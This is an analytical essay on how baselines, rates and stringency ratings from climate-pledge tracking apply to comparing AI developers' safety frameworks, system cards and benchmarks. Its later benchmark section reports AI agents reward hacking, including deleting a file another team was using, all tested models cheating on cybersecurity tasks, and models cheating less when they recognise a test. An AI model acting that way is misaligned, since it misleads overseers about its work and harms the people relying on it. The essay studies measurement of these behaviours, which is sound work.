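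2. They worked out what each pledge would let the country emit in 2030. For a cut from a past year or a forecast, they simply took off the promised percentage. For a target per unit of GDP, they multiplied the promised ratio by a projection of GDP, usually from the OECD. Where a country had listed only projects, they extended its emissions trend from 2006 to 2015.
3. They filled the gaps. Some pledges leave out land use or certain gases, so they extended the recent trend in those emissions. They also carried pledges that ended in 2025 forward to 2030.
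4. They compared each 2030 figure with the country's emissions in 2015, the latest year in their dataset.

Many countries had promised more on condition that they received money or technology. The main results assume that all such conditions are met.

For a cut from a past year or a forecast, the whole conversion fits in one line:

change from today = (baseline ÷ today's level) × (1 − promised cut) − 1

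Two invented countries each promise to cut emissions by 30 percent.

| | Baseline | Today | Allowed in target year | Change from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Forecast of 200 | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Country B | Past level of 100 | 80 | 70 | −12.5% |

Country A's forecast is twice its present emissions, so its pledge would require emissions to fall only if it promised a cut of more than 50 percent. Country B has already made 20 points of its 30-point cut. By the same calculation, Türkiye's pledge would have to exceed 56 percent to require emissions below the 2023 level.

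The choice of baseline also changes how real climate pledges compare. Russia and Australia made similar-sounding pledges, with Russia promising to cut emissions to 25 percent below 1990 levels and Australia to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels. Measured from 2015, Australia's pledge was a cut of about 9 percent and Russia's an increase of 13 percent. King and van den Bergh also compare Pakistan, which promised emissions 20 percent below its forecast, with Mexico, which promised 22 percent below its own. Pakistan's forecast had emissions growing by 241 percent from 2015, and Mexico's by 38 percent. Those figures imply that Pakistan's emissions could rise by 173 percent and Mexico's by about 8 percent. The published result for Mexico is a fall of 11 percent because it uses a larger pledge of 36 percent, which was conditional on outside support. Under either pledge, Mexico's emissions would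 be far closer to their 2015 level than Pakistan's.

Across all countries, the type of pledge went with large differences in the result.

| Type of pledge | Change in combined emissions, 2015 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cut from a past year | −16% |
| Projects with no emissions target | +29% |
| Cut from a forecast | +34% |
| Cut in emissions per unit of GDP | +61% |

These figures don't rank the baselines, because richer countries are more likely to count from a past year and also tend to have slower growth. King and van den Bergh grouped countries by emissions per person to allow for this, and pledges from a past year still tended to do better, though not in every group. Pledges of projects set no limit, so their figure describes recent trends. The 61 percent is due in large part to India, whose emissions from land use dropped sharply in the dataset just after the year from which its pledge counts.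 Without India, the regional totals give a rise of about 25 percent, less than for cuts from a forecast. Chile's result is a rise of more than 7,000 percent because its forests absorbed nearly as much as the country emitted in 2015, so the rise is measured against net emissions close to zero.

The method is most reliable for its original purpose, exposing pledges whose wording hides their effect. King and van den Bergh want countries to restate their own pledges this way, or the UNFCCC to do it as soon as it receives them. They suggest that Russia might have promised more if it could not have presented a 13 percent increase as a 25 percent cut. Nobody can test that, and they concede that the freedom to choose a format helped bring countries into the Paris Agreement.

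Converting countries' targets to a common 2015 baseline prevents each country from choosing its own, but someone still has to choose the common year. Using 2015 favours countries that were emitting heavily that year and gives no credit for earlier cuts. King and van den Bergh say that judging effort or fairness would need other measures.

### The baselines in AI safety frameworks

AI developers' frameworks use several kinds of baseline, sometimes within one document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) state their baselines most explicitly. The entries for Meta and Microsoft come from the policy texts that METR collected in December 2025.

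| Developer | What the rule concerns | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Removing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks | "Existing" obstacles, with no date |
| OpenAI | Producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Adding severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | A world without generative AI |
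| Google DeepMind | Substantially speeding up AI development | "Historical rates", with no date |
| Google DeepMind | Deciding whether a new version needs full testing | The last version that had full testing |
| Meta | Making a catastrophic scenario possible | Other means of doing it, since AI must "uniquely enable" it |
| Microsoft | Rating a model's help with weapons as low | Information that is already public |

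A baseline can drift unless it is tied to a date. Microsoft's lowest tier, for example, uses public information as its baseline. Once somebody publishes a dangerous method, a model that repeats it adds nothing to what is public, even if an earlier AI model helped produce the publication. "Historical rates" of AI progress could likewise mean the average of the past decade or of last year, when AI may already have been speeding up the work.

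A baseline date can be less fixed than it looks. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with existing tools. The framework gives 2021 as an example of the baseline year for this test, but makes it part of the definition of the biological threshold.

Some thresholds don't use a baseline. One of Google DeepMind's is reached when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team researching AI capabilities, at a similar cost. A model either has this ability or lacks it, so a developer can't make it look smaller by choosing a particular earlier model or year for comparison.

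A tracker that followed the climate method and tried to convert all these thresholds to one baseline would soon lack data. King and van den Bergh could look up almost any country's emissions in almost any year, but converting a threshold from 2021 tools to today's would require knowing how often novices succeeded at the same task with each. Researchers can still test an old model if its developer has kept it, but they can't test people as they were in 2021.

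### Comparing a model with its predecessor

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the safety tests they ran on it. The natural comparison is with the model it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) explains that no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists, "so the main model to baseline against is GPT-5.2 Thinking". The choice is reasonable, since both are general reasoning models, but OpenAI chose the baseline itself. The card also says that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards build on those for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out between the two.

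Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one tells existing users what will change when they switch. It can also be quite precise, because one company can run the same tests in the same way on both models. But it is nearly useless for comparing companies, because a developer that was careless with its last model can report a large improvement and still be behind a rival that reports none. Like a recent base year, this baseline leaves out the developer's earlier record, and it resets at every release.

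OpenAI's cards also rate models against the fixed thresholds in its framework, and these ratings don't depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three of the models it covers, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and none as High for self-improvement.

Google DeepMind uses its own earlier models for a different purpose, to decide when to repeat its full assessment of dangerous capabilities. A new version needs one if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the change could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. The company compares the new version with the last one that went through the full assessment, which may be several versions back, so small gains between versions can add up to a change that requires a new assessment.

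### How small steps add up

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or models make possible. "Existing" can mean only what is available without AI, or it can include every model released so far. In the second case, the baseline rises with each release.

Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI. A developer releases three models, each a little more helpful than the last. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model raises the success rate by 10 points or more over the previous model.

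| | Success rate | Rise over previous model | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 16% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Model 2 | 22% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Model 3 | 28% | 6 points | 18 points |

The trigger never fires, although novices now succeed nearly three times as often as they did unaided. If the baseline had been their success rate without AI, the trigger would have fired at Model 2. The developer may not have planned this, since a company that improves its product every two months will normally do so in small steps. Releasing the same improvement in a single jump of 18 points would set off the trigger at once.

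Google DeepMind compares each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, which would solve most of the problem if the company used the same 10-point trigger. If Model 1 had a full assessment and Model 2 scores 6 points higher, Model 2 doesn't need one, but a Model 3 that scores 12 points above Model 1 does. Scores could never rise by 10 points without a full assessment, whereas they could rise without limit if each model were compared only with the previous one. Google DeepMind's framework gives no number, so much depends on what the company counts as a material increase.

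Small steps are also harder to detect. By the usual formula for sample size, a trial needs about 670 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 16 to 22 percent at the standard significance level. Detecting the whole rise from 10 to 28 percent takes only about 70 per group. A developer that runs modest trials against its previous model could therefore truthfully report "no significant increase" every time, even as the rate climbed from 10 to 28 percent.

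The steps can also come from different companies. If one developer releases Model 1, a second releases Model 2, and the first then releases Model 3, each developer can truthfully say that it added only 6 points to what was already on the market.

### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is still the right measure for one important decision, whether to release a model, because a company making that choice can affect only what the release changes. If people can already download a model that brings novices to 28 percent, withholding another with the same ability protects nobody and deprives its users of any benefits. Measuring from a world without AI would mean blaming the company for harm it could not prevent. Any baseline also has to make some allowance for existing tools, or textbooks and search engines would fail the test too.

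Google DeepMind says in its framework that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It also says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI's framework goes further by letting the company adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

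The strength of the argument depends on whether the rival model's weights are public. Nobody can recall published weights, so the ability is permanently available and a second source adds little risk. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it, improve its safeguards or ban suspicious users. A second model with weak safeguards then gives attackers an alternative, so its marginal risk is larger than a comparison of the two models' abilities would suggest.

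The argument has a deeper problem when several companies use it at once. Suppose two developers each release a model that could, on its own, raise novices' success rate from 10 percent to 28 percent. Each could correctly say that holding back alone would have changed nothing, since the other model was available. Their marginal contributions therefore add up to zero, even though the rate rose by 18 points and would have stayed at 10 percent if both had held back. Marginal contribution can guide a single release, but it can't show whether the industry is becoming safer, and a tracker that relied on it would attribute most of the change to nobody.

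### What a fixed baseline leaves open

Measuring from a fixed point solves the problem of accumulation. In the example, Model 2 is 12 points above the unaided rate regardless of who built it or how many models came before. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI both work this way, but they can give different results. Suppose that better laboratory equipment and better websites raise the unaided success rate from 10 to 15 percent over five years, with no help from AI. A model that brings novices to 28 percent is then 18 points above what they could do with 2021 tools but only 13 above what they could do now without AI. Using the 2021 baseline attributes the extra 5 points to the model even though they came from other technology, so Google DeepMind's baseline comes closer to measuring what AI has added.

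Baselines that exclude AI help get harder to measure as time passes. A fair trial needs a control group without the model, and for OpenAI's threshold that group should have only the tools available in 2021. But search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, many web pages contain AI-written text, and participants may have learned from chatbots before the trial began. If the control group gets unnoticed help from AI, the model's contribution will look too small. The best remedy is to measure early how often people succeed without AI and keep the record, which is no longer possible for 2021.

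Fixing the baseline also does not determine how large a rise should count. OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that this could mean enabling 0.01 percent of them or all of them. In the example above, a company could agree that the baseline is 10 percent, measure Model 3 perfectly and still argue that an 18-point rise is not yet meaningful.

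A capability threshold is less useful for comparing models once they have all crossed it. In June 2025, OpenAI was preparing for models that approached its High threshold for biology. Thirteen months later, it treated even the smallest GPT-5.6 model as High. The rating still requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards on, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has just passed the threshold from one far beyond it. The next level, Critical, covers capabilities such as helping experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the gap between the two levels may be large. Readers have to judge models within that gap by comparing them with earlier models.

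A tracker would do better to ask developers for several comparisons than to choose a single baseline. Suppose a rival had already released a model that scored 28 percent, the same as Model 3. Model 3 would then be 18 points above people working without AI, 6 points above its predecessor and level with a model anyone could already use. The 18 points show how far the danger has grown, the 6 points show what this developer's latest step contributed, and the zero is relevant to whether holding the model back would have helped. A developer free to publish only one of these figures has a strong incentive to choose the zero.

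## Absolute levels, relative change and rates

After choosing a baseline, a tracker must still decide which figure to report. Suppose a chatbot handled 100 million conversations last year and failed in 1 percent of them, for example by giving dangerous advice. This year it handled 400 million and failed in 0.4 percent. The failure rate fell by more than half, but the number of failures rose from 1 million to 1.6 million.

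| Measure | Question it answers | This year's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How much is going wrong now? | 1.6 million failures |
| Absolute change | How much more or less is going wrong than before? | 0.6 million more failures |
| Percentage change | How large is the change compared with the starting point? | 60% more failures |
| Rate | How often does each use go wrong? | 0.4% of conversations |

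The failure rate also fell from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, a drop of 0.6 percentage points, or 60 percent of the original rate. The developer can correctly announce that failures have become 60 percent less common, and a critic can correctly reply that the number of failures has risen by 60 percent.

### Emissions per unit of GDP

Climate negotiators know this problem from pledges to cut emissions intensity, which is emissions per unit of GDP. A country's emissions equal its GDP multiplied by its intensity, so emissions rise unless intensity falls fast enough to offset GDP growth. Aldy and Pizer give figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1997 and 2012.

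| | Intensity, change per year | GDP, change per year | Total emissions, change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −2.6% | +2.2% | −6% |
| United Kingdom | −2.8% | +2.0% | −12% |
| Japan | 0% | +0.6% | +9% |
| India | −1.7% | +6.8% | +114% |
| China | −2.5% | +9.3% | +178% |

China and the United States cut their emissions per unit of GDP at almost the same rate. But China's total emissions nearly tripled while American emissions fell slightly, because China's economy grew about four times as fast.

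Falling emissions intensity is also weak evidence of effort. Aldy and Pizer note that it tends to fall automatically in growing economies as technology improves and economic structure changes. A country that builds modern factories and expands its service sector will usually emit less per dollar of output even if its government has no climate policy.

Intensity targets also often become harder to meet if the economy grows more slowly than forecast, and easier if it grows faster. Aldy and Pizer mention an alternative in which a country promises an emissions total and adjusts it by a set amount when growth differs from the forecast.

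The choice of units can also reverse a comparison. In 2012, India emitted more than three times as much carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP as the United States at market exchange rates, but slightly less after adjusting for what money buys in each country.

### When company climate standards accept a rate

The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets against the Paris temperature goal, accepts targets expressed as rates only under certain conditions. Its 2024 criteria normally require companies to cut absolute emissions, from their own operations and the energy they buy, by at least 4.2 percent of the base-year level each year. Companies in sectors such as power, steel and cement can instead set a target per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel, if they follow an approved pathway for the sector. The pathway bases the permitted rate on a limit on the sector's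 total emissions and on its expected production.

The rules are looser for emissions from suppliers and customers, which a company has less control over. It can promise to cut these emissions per unit of value added by 7 percent a year. That roughly halves the ratio in ten years, but total emissions will still rise if value added grows by more than about 7.5 percent a year.

Anyone tracking AI developers could adopt the principle that a rate target must be tied to a total. They could not use the same calculation, because AI safety has no agreed limit to start from, but they could ask any developer that reports a rate to report its volume of use as well.

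### Failure rate times volume

The same multiplication applies to AI:

total harm = failure rate × volume of use

This formula treats every failure as equally harmful. If some are worse than others, the total must also be multiplied by the average harm per failure. The formula can be used to check any claimed improvement. For example, a developer that cuts its failure rate by 60 percent reduces the total only if use grows to less than 2.5 times its earlier level, because 1 ÷ 0.4 is 2.5. In the opening example, use grew fourfold, which is above that limit.

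In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Dataconomy (2025) put the number affected at over a million people a week. The percentage describes ChatGPT's users rather than the quality of its answers, so it is not a failure rate.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that an update had reduced responses falling short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the topic. The television station KTNV reported a reduction of about 65 percent for suicide and self-harm.

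We can't tell from a 65 percent cut how many people still got a poor answer. Suppose 1.2 million people a week have such conversations, which is 0.15 percent of 800 million. If ChatGPT used to give 20 percent of them a poor answer, it now does so for 7 percent, or 84,000 people a week. If it used to do so for 2 percent, 8,400 people a week still get a poor answer. But if OpenAI's estimate is right, the update almost certainly reduced the number of poor answers, because the number of these conversations would have had to nearly triple to cancel out the improvement.

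Totals also determine how much work a safeguard creates. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If the share of messages needing review halves while the number of messages quadruples, such a team has twice as much to read. Failures to alert people outside the company also matter. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered one such failure in the month OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

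A failure rate can fall without any safety work, much as emissions intensity can fall without any cut in emissions. Suppose a chatbot fails in 500,000 of its 10 million conversations about health, or 5 percent, and in none of its 40 million conversations about other subjects. Its overall failure rate is 1 percent. If people then use it for another 50 million harmless conversations about homework, the overall rate drops to 0.5 percent, although the chatbot still fails in 500,000 conversations about health. A tracker can avoid this problem by asking for a separate rate for each sensitive subject.

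Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehavior by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its automated classifier rated 121 of the reports severe. The reports are unverified, and the collection does not measure how much people used the agents. If the monthly count doubled, agents might have become worse, people might be using them twice as much, or more users might be posting their complaints.

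### When a rate is fairer

Rates are better than counts for comparing developers of different sizes. Suppose a large developer's product fails in 0.4 percent of 400 million conversations, and a small developer's fails in 5 percent of 10 million. The large developer's product has more failures, 1.6 million compared with 500,000, but anyone choosing between the two should prefer it.

Ranking by totals would also discourage a careful developer from growing. If all the small developer's users switched to the large one, the large developer's failures would rise by 40,000 and the small one's would fall by 500,000. There would be 460,000 fewer failures overall, but the large developer's total would be worse. *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts across Countries* (Pizer, Aldy and Akimoto, 2015) makes the equivalent point about emissions intensity, which avoids treating a country as a climate laggard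 just because its economy grew faster, or rewarding one just because its economy shrank.

This reasoning works for frequent, limited harms. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a model that helps one group release a dangerous pathogen has done enormous damage no matter how many harmless conversations it has had. For those risks, a low rate is reassuring only if even one event is unlikely across all the model's use.

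### OpenAI's 20 percent of compute

Some pledges concern resources instead of results, and it can be hard to tell whether they promise a share or a fixed amount. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. This was a fixed amount, though many readers would take it to mean a fifth of the company's computing power, and computing power that OpenAI acquired later did not count.

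Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a pledge, and it keeps its safety team at 20 units while doubling its total every year. The team's share will fall from 20 percent to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three, even though the company has kept its promise.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune also reported that it was unclear whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. A company could use the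 last reading to postpone almost the whole commitment until 2027 without technically breaking it.

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. This version left out the 2023 date, so the pledge could be far larger because it would grow with OpenAI's compute. But it covered much more than one team's research. If training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as a safety effort, OpenAI might reach 20 percent without giving any more compute to the problem it created the team to solve.

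In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", without specifying how much would go to each. A fixed sum, unlike a percentage, doesn't depend on how the total is defined, but it doesn't show whether spending on safety keeps pace with spending on more capable models. A developer could make its pledge easy to follow by publishing both the amount it spends on a defined kind of safety work and that amount as a share of its current spending.

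### How a poor start helps

A poor starting point makes later progress look better, as OpenAI's October 2025 update shows within one product. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports how often ChatGPT followed the company's rules in tests before and after the update. The last three columns are calculated from those scores.

| Subject | Before | After | Gain in percentage points | Rise in good responses | Fall in bad responses |
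|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 65 | 241% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 14 | 18% | 61% |

ChatGPT ended up about equally good at both, but its progress on psychosis looks much greater by every measure because it started out much worse there. If the rows were two companies, ranking them by improvement would favor the one that had previously mishandled nearly three-quarters of its test conversations.

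The size of an improvement also looks different depending on whether a developer counts good or bad responses. For responses about suicide, an 18 percent rise in good responses and a 61 percent fall in bad ones describe the same update. Counting bad responses is more natural when each one can do harm, but it can make a small gain look dramatic for a developer with high scores, since going from 98 to 99 percent good responses halves the bad ones.

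A tracker can still learn something useful from improvement, such as whether a company responds when it finds a problem. To compare companies, though, the tracker needs current levels, measured the same way for each.

### The same tests for every developer

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than o3 or its own models to help with simulated misuse.

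How models rank on factual accuracy can depend on whether their errors are divided by the number of questions asked or the number answered. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 36 wrong. The first has a lower error rate per question asked, 15 percent against 36 percent, but a higher error rate per question answered, 50 percent against 40 percent.

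A limitation of the exercise was that each company had designed its tests while working on its own models. An outside tester avoids that particular problem. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company writes the tests itself, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes every result.

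One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan tests each model several times in each of 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats.

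| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These are levels on a common scale, so a developer gains nothing by choosing a convenient predecessor to compare against. They also give more information than a yes-or-no result. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. That result shows how widespread the problem is, but it doesn't distinguish a model that cheats once in a hundred runs from one that cheats in half of them.

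Small differences in Gray Swan's table mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it may be nearly as honest as GPT-6.2 Astra or barely better than Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a reason to want other groups to run similar tests, though they are not evidence of bias in favour of OpenAI's models.

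Other benchmarks differ in ways that affect the rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip checks or tamper with the scoring, and linked some of the tasks in chains to imitate longer jobs. An agent has more opportunities to cheat in a long job than in a short one, so a rate per run means little without the length of the run.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's model in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. On a wider set of tests,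 peralice found average cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5, although the two models tie at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's ranking. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Even so, a common test compares models fairly only if they are about equally likely to notice that they are being tested.

### Progress near the limit of a test

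A model that almost never fails a test has little room to improve on it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8 percent of runs, so even a perfect successor could improve by only 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic cut its cheating rate by 10 points between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google could claim a cut of nearly 55 points for Gemini 4 Neon if it used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the baseline, even though Neon still cheats ten times as often as Astra. Ranking developers by percentage points gained would therefore put Astra's developer last, although Astra has the lowest cheating rate.

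Percentage change creates the opposite problem. A drop in the failure rate from 0.8 to 0.4 percent is a 50 percent improvement, but with this few failures it could easily be chance. A model whose failure rate rose from 0.8 to 1.6 percent would appear twice as bad.

The usual remedy is a harder test, such as one that allows more attempts. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological weapons misuse, a single attack gets past GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 percent of the time and past Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 36 percent of the time against Astra and 62 percent against Neon. The gap between the models would grow from 3 points to 26, and both would have plenty of room to improve. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some requests may never work, so testers have to run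 the repeated attacks instead of calculating the result. Allowing repeated attempts is also more realistic, because a determined attacker will not stop after one refusal.

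## Rating how demanding a target is

A shared test can show how a developer's model behaves, but not whether the developer has promised enough. That depends on the target's stringency, or how much it demands. The wording alone is a poor guide to stringency. For example, Türkiye's promise to cut emissions by 42 percent sounds strict, but the country could drop some of its existing policies and still meet that target.

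A tracker therefore needs a benchmark that the actor did not choose. Pizer and colleagues describe three ways to judge a climate pledge: rank it among all the others, compare it with the pledges of similar countries, or measure it against an absolute standard. Rankings and peer comparisons identify leaders and laggards, but only an absolute standard can show whether a target is enough, because the leader of a lax group may still be doing too little.

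### The least-cost benchmark

One of the Climate Action Tracker's standards is the cheapest route by which the world could meet the Paris temperature goal. In Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways*, the analysts turn that global route into a figure for each country in four steps:

1. They collect scenarios from models that simulate energy, land use, the economy and the climate together, and that look for the cheapest way to meet a given limit. The original collection held 414 scenarios from 13 models, with warming that ranged from 1.5°C to more than 4°C.
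2. They discard scenarios that remove implausible amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, such as more than 5 billion tonnes in 2050 from burning plants for energy and burying the carbon.
3. They divide each scenario's emissions among countries, because the models cover only five world regions. For most sectors, they start from a country's 2015 emissions and assume that emissions per unit of GDP will converge across its region by 2100.
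4. They group the scenarios by warming and use the median national figure in each group as a threshold.

Climate Action Tracker rates a target by which two thresholds it falls between, and its *CAT rating methodology* assigns a range of warming to each rating. The tracker moved to a newer set of scenarios in September 2023.

| Rating | Warming if every country took the same approach |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Within the 1.5°C limit |
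| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2 to 3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3 to 4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

Suppose a country's thresholds for 2035 are 60 million tonnes for 2°C, 90 million for 3°C and 120 million for 4°C. If it promises to emit no more than 80 million tonnes, its target is "Insufficient".

### If every country did the same

Countries take "the same approach" when each emits at the equivalent point in its own range, which need not mean the same tonnage or percentage cut. The national figures come from dividing up a global total, so they add up to roughly that total, and a climate model can estimate the resulting warming.

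This makes it possible to rate a small emitter. Türkiye's pledge allows 643 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, little more than 1 percent of the expected world total, so no choice Türkiye makes will change the global temperature much. The label is based on the standard Türkiye has set, regardless of how little its emissions affect the temperature. It is not a forecast, since actual warming depends on what all the other countries do.

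The label's accuracy depends on the scenarios behind it. The tracker's analysts acknowledge that the models rely heavily on forests and other land outside the developed world to absorb carbon, and that they keep fossil fuels in use long after countries could phase them out. The pathways therefore show rich countries reaching net zero later than they could, which makes those countries' targets look stricter than they are. The assumption that emissions per unit of GDP converge by 2100 is also a convention, and a different date would shift the burden between richer and poorer countries in the same region.

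The cheapest route also doesn't determine who should pay for it, so the tracker separately rates targets against fair-share ranges. The tracker gives no warming range for a country's overall rating, which averages several elements.

### Rating effort by its cost

Another way to rate a target is by what a country gives up to meet it. Pizer and colleagues consider measuring this by prices or by total costs. A carbon price, which is what a firm pays to emit one more tonne, shows how strongly a policy pushes firms to cut emissions. But it misses regulations such as efficiency standards, and a government can cancel its effect by lowering other taxes on the same firms. Energy prices reflect those tax changes, but they also reflect luck, such as a large supply of cheap gas. The total cost of climate policy as a share of GDP is the most comprehensive measure, but estimating it requires a model.

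The model divides the world into 54 regions and includes more than 200 energy technologies. For each 2015 pledge, it calculated the carbon price that would meet the target most cheaply, and the total cost. Its forecast of emissions without the pledges left out existing climate policies, so that countries got credit for measures they had already taken.

| | United States | European Union | China |
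|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions compared with 2005 | −27% | −35% | +117% |
| Emissions per unit of GDP, change per year to 2030 | −3.5% | −3.4% | −4.3% |
| Emissions compared with the 2030 forecast | −36% | −42% | About 0 |
| Petrol price in 2025, per litre | $0.80 | $1.90 | $1.20 |
| Cost of the last tonne cut | $64 | $166 | $0 |
| Total cost as a share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | About 0 |

China ranks first on cuts in emissions per unit of GDP and last on cost, because in the model its economy becomes that much cleaner even without a pledge. Petrol also costs more in China than in the United States, although China's pledge costs nothing. The European Union pays about twice as large a share of GDP as the United States for a cut only slightly deeper relative to the forecast.

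The estimate of zero for China is not robust. In Pizer and colleagues' June 2015 version, written before China had submitted its formal pledge, the same model put the cost of the last tonne at $5 and China's 2030 emissions at 12 percent below the forecast. By November, the estimate of those emissions had risen from 15.0 to 17.4 billion tonnes. Pizer and colleagues call the results preliminary and accept that China's effort could appear greater under other assumptions about its growth.

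Ranking countries by effort can give a different order than ranking them by outcome, even when the estimates are accurate. Suppose two countries each cut emissions by 10 million tonnes, one for $200 million with a well-designed tax and the other for $1 billion with badly designed subsidies. The outcomes are equal, but the second country appears to try five times as hard if effort is measured by cost. Pizer and colleagues suggest also calculating the lowest possible cost of the same cut, which in this example would be $200 million for both.

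### Effort at an AI company

No published tracker appears to rate AI developers by cost, but the climate metrics have rough counterparts. The shares of a developer's staff and computing power that go to safety resemble climate costs as a share of GDP. Delaying a release also costs money. A developer that expects a new model to earn $50 million a week gives up as much as $150 million if it holds the model back for three weeks to repair a safeguard.

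These figures have the same weakness as climate costs. A rival that repairs the same fault in one week gives up only $50 million, though its model is just as safe. A tracker would also have to know why a release was late, since companies delay products for commercial reasons and could describe any delay as caution. And because AI safety has no agreed unit of risk, nobody can calculate an equivalent to a price per tonne.

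The effort a company puts into safety also may not match the risk it poses. A company whose models are too weak to help anyone build a weapon poses little risk of that kind even if it makes no effort, while a company with the most capable models might spend more on safety than all its rivals and still pose the greatest risk. Measuring effort can show who is taking the problem seriously, but a tracker needs a separate standard for whether the result is safe enough.

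### What the frameworks have in common

Existing comparisons of AI developers look mainly at what their safety frameworks contain. METR's *Common Elements* counts shared elements across twelve frameworks without grading them. Eleven of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Only the Google DeepMind and NVIDIA frameworks include manipulation of people as a separate danger.

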